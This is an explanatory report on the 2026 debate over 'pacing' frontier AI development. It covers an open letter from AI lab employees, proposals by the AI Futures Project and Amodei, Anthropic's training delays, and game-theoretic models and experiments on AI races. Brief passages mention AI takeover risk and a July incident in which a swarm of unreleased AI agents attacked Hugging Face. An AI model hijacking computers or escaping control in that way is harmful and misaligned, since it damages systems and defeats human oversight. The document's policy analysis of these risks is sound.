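Supporters of pacing want to slow the commercial competition between AI companies without ending it. A rule would hold back every American frontier developer, the companies would use the extra time for safety research, and export controls would keep China far enough behind that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. The plan therefore needs safety research, binding rules and a national lead together.

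### The open letter

Pacing became a public cause on 28 July 2026, about a week after news broke of the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324 a few days later.

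The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society might need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

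The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this made the letter easier to sign for people who disagree about how great the danger is or when to act. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

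The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes an early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. xAI was absent. The letter shows that many senior people want the option of slowing down, but it gives little evidence of what the 96 percent of employees who had not signed think.

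Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, thought the letter was too soft. In his view, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately.

### How a government could slow developers down

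The AI Futures Project had already published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which starts with an agreement between countries and leaves serious domestic regulation until later. Under the plan, countries would make all their AI research public and modify data centres so that they could run existing models but not train new ones. Chips would pile up during a long slowdown, and if the agreement collapsed, developers could use them all at once to make very rapid progress. The group proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against this.

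After the letter, the group spent most of a week working out what the United States could do by itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project describes four options:

1. A temporary pause. Companies would use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, which would leave none for training new ones.
2. Fixed shares of computing power. Companies might have to devote at least 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research.
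3. A limit on which models can help with AI research. Companies could use only models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. A ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would require it to stay below a set level.

The fixed shares would be a drastic change. In Gan's starting scenario, capability research gets half of a developer's computing power, so a limit of 5 percent would cut that share by nine-tenths. To deter companies from relabeling capability work as safety work, the proposal would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that hid capability research there would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors.

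The risk ceiling would still permit a high risk of an AI takeover. As an illustration, the group suggests limiting the chance of an irreversible takeover to about 1 percent per company per month. With three companies at that limit, the combined chance would reach about 40 percent in 17 months. The group suggests a limit this high because, in the same illustration, it puts the risk of full-speed development at 75 percent and doubts that the United States alone could get much below 40 percent while staying ahead of China. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

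Fixed shares are easier to check than risk, and a government could not easily use them to punish a company it disliked. But most of the extra time they provide comes early, when AI is less dangerous and also less useful for safety research. A risk ceiling could slow companies at the most dangerous moments and would reward them for choosing safer designs. But it would depend on assessors' judgement, and companies would press them for lenient estimates.

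The group's members are confident that hard pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether hard pacing should start now, but all support trying a moderate version immediately so that officials and companies learn how to do it.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei became the best-known supporter of an actual slowdown. He said he had changed his mind because recursive self-improvement had sped up progress since the summer, and because of the July incident. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not treat the incident as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

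He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time for alignment. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* lists more specific uses for that time: better interpretability, stronger methods of control, independent auditors with plenty of practice, thorough investigations of individual incidents, and preparation for biological attacks.

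Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives outside assessors, such as the evaluation group METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
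3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

The evaluators matter most, because without them a company could promise to slow down and carry on in private. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Without waiting for its competitors, Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators and has since begun working with them.

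Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the essay within hours. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The other chief executives gave up little by agreeing, since the essay did not commit them to anything.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

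1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test and audit frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
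5. The government blocks companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The proposal goes further than the system Amodei suggested in June for approving models before their release. It would also let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The government could therefore act against unreleased models like those that attacked Hugging Face.

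The waiting period is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Developers already use AI for many routine parts of research, such as writing code to filter data, so a complete ban would be hard to define. A waiting period lets developers continue that work with older models. But evaluators would still have to decide whether a particular use of a new model counted as capability research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn this with practice.

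Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. To protect the American lead in the meantime, Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls.

Supporters of pacing disagree about the fifth principle, which resembles the risk ceiling because somebody has to judge whether safety has improved enough. The AI Futures Project considers such a system ideal if a government could run it well, but would begin with something simpler. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the group, prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Judgments of risk are still too uncertain to avoid disputes, but Lifland would rather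 give the government the power to block dangerous models than leave the decision to the companies.

### What Anthropic has done

Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without a law requiring them. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

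Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research, though safety and security researchers can use it straight away. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of at least 60 days. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Other measures may matter as much. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI joined the call for guardrails.

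### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". He writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

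While the training run waits, Anthropic's researchers can still develop better methods, and the model they start training in January can use whatever they have learned since November. They can also run experiments on the chips that the training run would have occupied. The company mainly loses the new model's help with research during those six weeks.

That loss can be small. Suppose, to use an invented number, that the new model would have made research 6 percent faster. Going without it for 42 days would then mean losing about two and a half days' worth of research. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would mean losing 42 days' worth, so such a delay matters more as recursive self-improvement gets stronger.

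A waiting period directly slows recursive self-improvement by keeping each new model from speeding up work on the next. The AI Futures Project expects it to have a larger effect, even though the wait itself is shorter.

| Measure | Median delay, according to Lifland |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
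| 60- to 90-day wait throughout the same period | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

These forecasts come from a model, and Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. They also generously assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Anthropic's 14-day experiment might not last that long.

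The number of days also doesn't fully measure what Anthropic's delay achieves. If the company uses the six weeks to protect its weights, its next model will be harder to steal, whenever dangerous capabilities arrive. But because research continues, Anthropic also loses less ground than Amodei's comparison with its competitors suggests.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

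### Would slowing down help China?

Supporters of a national lead can object that every month of American restraint helps China. Amodei shares their fear, but he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would not have to be permanent. China might choose to slow down too, because its leaders also want AI to be safe, or the two countries might reach an agreement later. If China instead came close to dominance, American companies could speed up again.

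Security may be the best argument for slowing development. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Slowing capability research while rushing to improve security could give the United States a longer lead when it matters most.

This answer works only if companies improve their security during the slowdown. The promise to speed up again also depends on the government noticing China's progress in time. A Chinese project that kept its best models secret could make the American lead look longer than it was.

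### Should a leading company set the pace?

Another objection is that pacing benefits Anthropic. The blogger Rod Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning a barrier that protects an established company from competitors. He sees talk of catastrophe as part of Anthropic's marketing.

Anthropic has a financial interest in how people see it. It went public on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), its shares rose eleven days later on news of the delay, though the company was also facing growing criticism from people who work on AI safety. If investors reward caution, announcing a delay is weaker evidence that the company is making a sacrifice.

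But the five principles would not straightforwardly protect Anthropic from competitors. They apply only at or near the frontier, so a small company with weaker models would be exempt. A waiting period would most burden the company with the best model, because it has the most to gain from using that model in its research. The fifth principle could more easily become a barrier, because an established company could help define how much safety is enough, and a newcomer approaching the frontier would then have to meet a standard its competitor had shaped.

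A conflict of interest is a good reason for the government to set the rules and choose the evaluators, which is broadly what Amodei proposes. But it does little to justify letting competition set the pace of AI development, since every competing company has a financial interest too.

### Does the plan do too little?

The critics most worried about loss of control think Amodei's slowdown is far too short. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead would allow. He does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. On this view, a domestic slowdown is useful, but only an agreement with China can provide enough time.

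He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz thinks that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

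How much each of them wants to slow development therefore depends on how hard alignment is. If a year or two of concentrated work would be enough to solve it, Amodei's plan could remove much of the danger without a treaty. If the work would take a decade, his plan would mostly provide time to negotiate one.

### The tension in the plan

Pacing requires a lead large enough that the leader can slow down and stay ahead, but companies and countries speed each other up by trying to get one. Amodei acknowledges this problem for companies. He wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. For instance, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This influence is stronger if Anthropic leads the market, "but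 being ahead also accelerates the field".

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic starts both a race towards better practices and a race towards superintelligence. Amodei weakens the case for staying in the lead by conceding that a company that is behind can also influence others, though less strongly.

A comment by Roger Dearnaley under StanislavKrym's post helps to explain why Anthropic asks for a slowdown but does not stop alone. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. It would then expect stopping alone to lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 points. But three companies could each believe this about themselves, and none would stop, although at most one of them could be the most careful. Under a rule that applied to all three, none would have to stop alone.

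No such rule binds countries. Export controls can lengthen the American lead without making American companies go faster, so they fit Amodei's plan better than a crash programme would. But his third step also needs China's cooperation, and Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Lifland would have the United States show restraint first and then negotiate, while Amodei would keep the chip controls and negotiate with a lead. If Beijing sees those controls as an attempt to defeat it, they could make a global slowdown harder to reach, even as they give the United States room to slow down.

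## What formal models say about competition and safety

Amodei's plan assumes that competition pushes AI companies to go faster than is safe, and that a country with a lead can afford to be more careful. Researchers have examined both ideas with mathematical models. They specify what the competitors want and can choose, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice. A model can show whether a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not whether real companies and governments meet those assumptions.

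### How a lead can buy safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

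A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity, which measures how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The leader's safety level then depends on what its closest rival would do:

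1. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety level.
2. To win instead, the rival has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. Its own safety level has to be just below the leader's safety level minus the leader's lead, so winning is worth almost exactly that amount.
3. The rival prefers to lose if (1 − enmity) × safety is at least safety − lead. This is true as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than lead ÷ enmity.
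4. The leader chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the rival to overtake it.

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by losing. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

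Complete safety lowers the score by one unit, so this formula gives the lead as a fraction of that reduction. If complete safety took ten months, the leader would need to be five months ahead when enmity is 0.5 and ten months ahead when it is 1.

Reducing enmity therefore works as well as lengthening the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this to a proposal that companies promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. Suppose companies with an enmity of 0.5 pledge three-quarters of such profits to good causes, and value donated money half as much as money they keep. Their effective enmity falls to 0.2, so a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. The weak point is enforcement, because a company that won the race might be powerful enough to break its promise.

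Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. The danger also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
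|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 56 percent | 72 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but the last two rows of the table show an exception. The order of those rows reverses if enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2. Two teams then face a 33 percent risk if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

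The weakest assumption is that the team with the higher score always wins, so that a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their model, the odds of winning depend on the gap in scores and on how decisive the race is:

odds of A beating B = exp(decisiveness × (A's score − B's score))

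Decisiveness measures how much the score, rather than luck, determines the winner. A country whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, a 77 percent chance if it is 6, and is almost certain to win if it is 30. In an illustration of the model, publishing everyone's capabilities increases the danger only when decisiveness is above 6. Countries compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety when they learn that they are close. Luck weakens the second effect because cutting safety then does less to improve a country's chance of winning.

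The missile gap is one of the paper's historical examples, since better information would have shown the United States that it did not need to hurry. News of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after the Soviet success became public, and the United States launched its own satellite about four months later.

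Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous because each country's own precautions protect it less. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between countries, finds that a wider gap between leader and follower reduces the danger when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A likely reason is that a country that sees defeat as a catastrophe has little to lose by using an unsafe system.

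### Why more companies put more into speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of companies affects the race to build AGI. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

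One simple explanation is that a company's own precautions matter most if it wins. If all the companies are equal, each wins half the time in a race of two and a tenth of the time in a race of ten. Speed remains valuable in the larger race because it can take the prize from any of the other companies.

Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose, for example, that winning safely is worth 50 to a company, and that every company loses 100 in a catastrophe. AGI is then worth having, even for the winner, only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in three. If that chance is 30 percent with three companies, 35 percent with four and 40 percent with five, the critical number lies between three and four.

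With five companies, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected result is 0.6 × 50 ÷ 5 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one company leaves, the other four continue, and the company that left still faces a 35 percent chance of losing 100, an expected result of −35, so it does slightly better by staying in the race.

Dziuda gives the same reasoning in a research summary published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it competed, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation but still invest billions of dollars in development.

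The critical number also affects whether a government should limit computing power. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few companies, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but with many companies it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few frontier developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider mergers, a cautious public AI project, and credible commitments to go slowly more promising in some circumstances. If one company can convince its rivals that it will be careful, they become more careful too.

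The model's least realistic assumption is that the pool of resources is fixed. A new AI company usually brings new investors and buys more chips, so competition can increase total spending on both speed and safety. Mergers also put more power in fewer hands, a drawback that matters in the wider debate but that the model leaves out.

Competition can lead companies to release AI too early or too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model when companies release AI whose safety is uncertain. If being first brings a large advantage, companies may release it too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a company may also wait too long, because it can learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk itself.

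### When companies would slow down without a law

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can watch each other and react. At every moment, each company chooses a speed, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, the highest capability that is safe with current knowledge, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits. The danger can grow as the leader gets further above the threshold.

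Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Three numbers determine whether the companies race:

- g is the speed of safety progress, as a fraction of full speed.
- α is how much a unit of a company's own capability adds to its profits.
- β is how much a unit of its rival's capability takes away.

"Danger" means the constant risk that would harm racing companies as much as the changing risk they face. If the danger is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the companies race. If it is above (1 − g) × α, they can sustain a safe pace, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, they may do either.

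For example, suppose that a company at full speed gains one unit of capability a year and safety progresses half as fast. Each unit adds about 40 percent to a company's own profits and takes about 20 percent from its rival's. A company that races then gains half a unit a year more than it would at a safe pace. If both race, their profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than if both keep to the safe pace, so they race when the risk of disaster is below 10 percent a year.

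A company that slows down while its rival races gives up 20 points of growth a year. At a risk between 10 and 20 percent, both companies would therefore prefer to slow down together, but each would race if its rival did. This is the same trust problem as in the two-country game described earlier. At a risk above 20 percent, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival keeps racing.

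Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If safety advances at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the limits in the example fall to 5 and 10 percent. A constant 15 percent risk, which could previously have led to either outcome, now rules out constant racing.

However, pacing has to begin before the leader is far above the safety threshold. Beyond that point, the leader keeps racing even in the equilibrium that favours pacing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much, and the danger would continue during the wait. A leader that does slow down lets its rival draw level before both companies advance at the safe pace. In Amodei's plan, by contrast, the United States slows down but stays ahead.

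Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose a company releases its models a year after building them, and its rival can't see them until then. If the company races secretly, it can build up half a unit of lead before its rival notices and starts racing too. It keeps that lead afterwards, so the threat of retaliation deters it less.

Pacing can work with a much longer delay when the danger is greater. With the same invented numbers and companies that discount future profits by 30 percent a year, the paper's formula allows a delay of about six months if the risk is 11 percent a year, and about three years if it is 15 percent. If the risk is below 10 percent, no amount of openness makes pacing work. Fudenberg and Koh point out that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. Even with openness, both companies might still race at moderate levels of danger.

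The model's most doubtful assumption is that companies know where the safety threshold is and face no risk below it. Without an agreed test for control, real developers may disagree about whether they have crossed the threshold, and the more optimistic ones may keep going. The model also treats the speed of safety research as constant, so companies cannot use a pause to make that research go faster.

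### The price of a month's delay

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares three competing American developers with the same three under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

The model separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from running AI at its current level of capability, so it accumulates with every month spent at that level. Step hazard comes from training something stronger that nobody understands yet, so it accumulates with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

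danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−safety knowledge)

Slowing down therefore means that people live with each level of danger for longer but know more about safety when they reach the next. In the main scenario, a year of safety research cuts all later danger by almost two-thirds, so delay is usually worthwhile.

Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay has to reduce the total danger before developers will accept it. Under a common rule, this hurdle is 0.25 percent, which is just the monthly rate at which the developers discount future profits. For a racing developer it is:

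hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers (3), r is the discount rate (0.25 percent a month), κ is how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning (7.5 percent), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). With these values, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent, 33 times as high as under the rule. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality contributes 0.5 because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the contest for the prize contributes the other 7.5.

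Suppose another month of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50 to 48 percent. That is a relative reduction of 4 percent, so developers would accept the delay under a common rule but reject it in a race.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
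| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds, but still competes for the prize | 3.1 percent | Not given | 33 percent |
| No reward for being first | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

The common rule that reduces the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent comes close to a ban on capability research for more than five years. A year's delay, which is nearer to what Amodei has in mind, leaves the chance at 47 percent. The third row is roughly what ideal liability law might achieve by making developers pay for all the harm they cause. Such a law would help a great deal, but developers would still have a reason to compete with one another for the prize.

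These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The 8.3 percent hurdle therefore follows from the assumed speed, and nobody has measured it in a real company.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent and a common rule reduces the chance to about 4 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though the survey questions are not about a full-speed takeoff. If the chance is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make developers race faster than assumed in the model.

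In the model, safety research lowers the danger, but developers respond by racing harder. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and nothing else changed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But developers would raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. When safety research is more productive than in the main scenario, faster racing typically cancels a quarter to a third of the benefit.

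Requiring every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, has a similar effect. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, while developers put the remaining 75 percent of their computing power into capability research. No real company could afford that, because it would leave no computing power for customers. Developers do it in the model because their payoffs exclude revenue during the takeoff, so the model probably overstates how much they would speed up.

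Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule for all three. If one developer alone cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. But if the prize is small compared with the rest of a company's value, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up.

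Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on speed. Developers would still gain as much from going faster, so the race would continue at the same pace. The audits could reduce the danger by leading companies to do more safety work. But even if they raised every company's safety share to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also governed capability research. Turning the accord into law would not change this unless the law limited speed. However, the model does not measure how well audits work, so these figures leave out any harm an auditor could prevent by finding a dangerous fault before a company used an AI system.

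The most important omission for policy is foreign competition. A 69-month takeoff would give Chinese developers far more time than they need to close a gap of less than a year. The low figures for a common rule therefore apply only if the rule binds every developer that could reach the frontier, or if something else holds the others back.

### Where the models disagree

*Racing to the Precipice* gives the clearest support for the idea that a lead improves safety, but only if the follower would rather lose than cause a disaster. Enmity is probably higher between the United States and China than between two American companies, so a lead of the same length may improve safety less between countries. In Gan's model, developers start level, and the wish for a lead is the main reason they rush. A lead can therefore be useful to a country that already has one, even if the effort to gain it makes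 everyone less safe.

The models also disagree about whether greater danger makes competitors more careful. Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger stops constant racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect when rivals deploy their systems, because it would hurt each of them equally whoever caused it, much as in the example of the five companies. The effect of greater danger depends on how much one competitor's restraint reduces the total danger. With two companies, one company's restraint can reduce the danger a great deal, but with many rivals close behind, another company will probably take the same risk soon afterwards.

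The models differ on whether voluntary restraint can work. In Gan's model, a promise to go slowly does not hold because each developer would gain by breaking it. But developers in that model choose one share of computing power for the whole takeoff, so they cannot punish a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can punish cheating, and the threat of a renewed race sometimes deters it. Voluntary agreements therefore have the best chance when there are few competitors, the danger is high and each competitor can quickly see what the others are doing.

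That makes openness more valuable than it is in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose their safety level once and can learn only how close the race is. Gan considers a more radical openness, in which developers publish all their capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse the findings would get them too.

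Safety research helps in both of the 2026 models that vary its progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes companies more willing to pace their development, while in Gan's it makes them race harder but still leaves everyone safer. In Gan's model, a rule on speed is also worth having only if safety research produces new knowledge. Otherwise, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even developers under a common rule would choose not to slow down.

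## What experiments and company conduct show about competition and safety

Formal models show what competitors would do if they followed the assumed incentives. Researchers have also observed how people behave in artificial races, and AI companies have left a record of promises, accidents and resignations.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play companies competing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Players also earned more points immediately by choosing Unsafe. They got 2.4 points if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. From the fifth round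 on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

A player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

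The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held, and the 60 and 90 percent groups behaved almost identically. The researchers later added the 10 percent group, and the effect sizes suggest that this group chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

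The size of the prize may explain why a higher risk made so little difference. Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would tie and get 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once would win outright with about 110 points if the other did not react. Even in the 90 percent group, that player's risk of a setback would be only 10 percent, which leaves an expected score of about 99.

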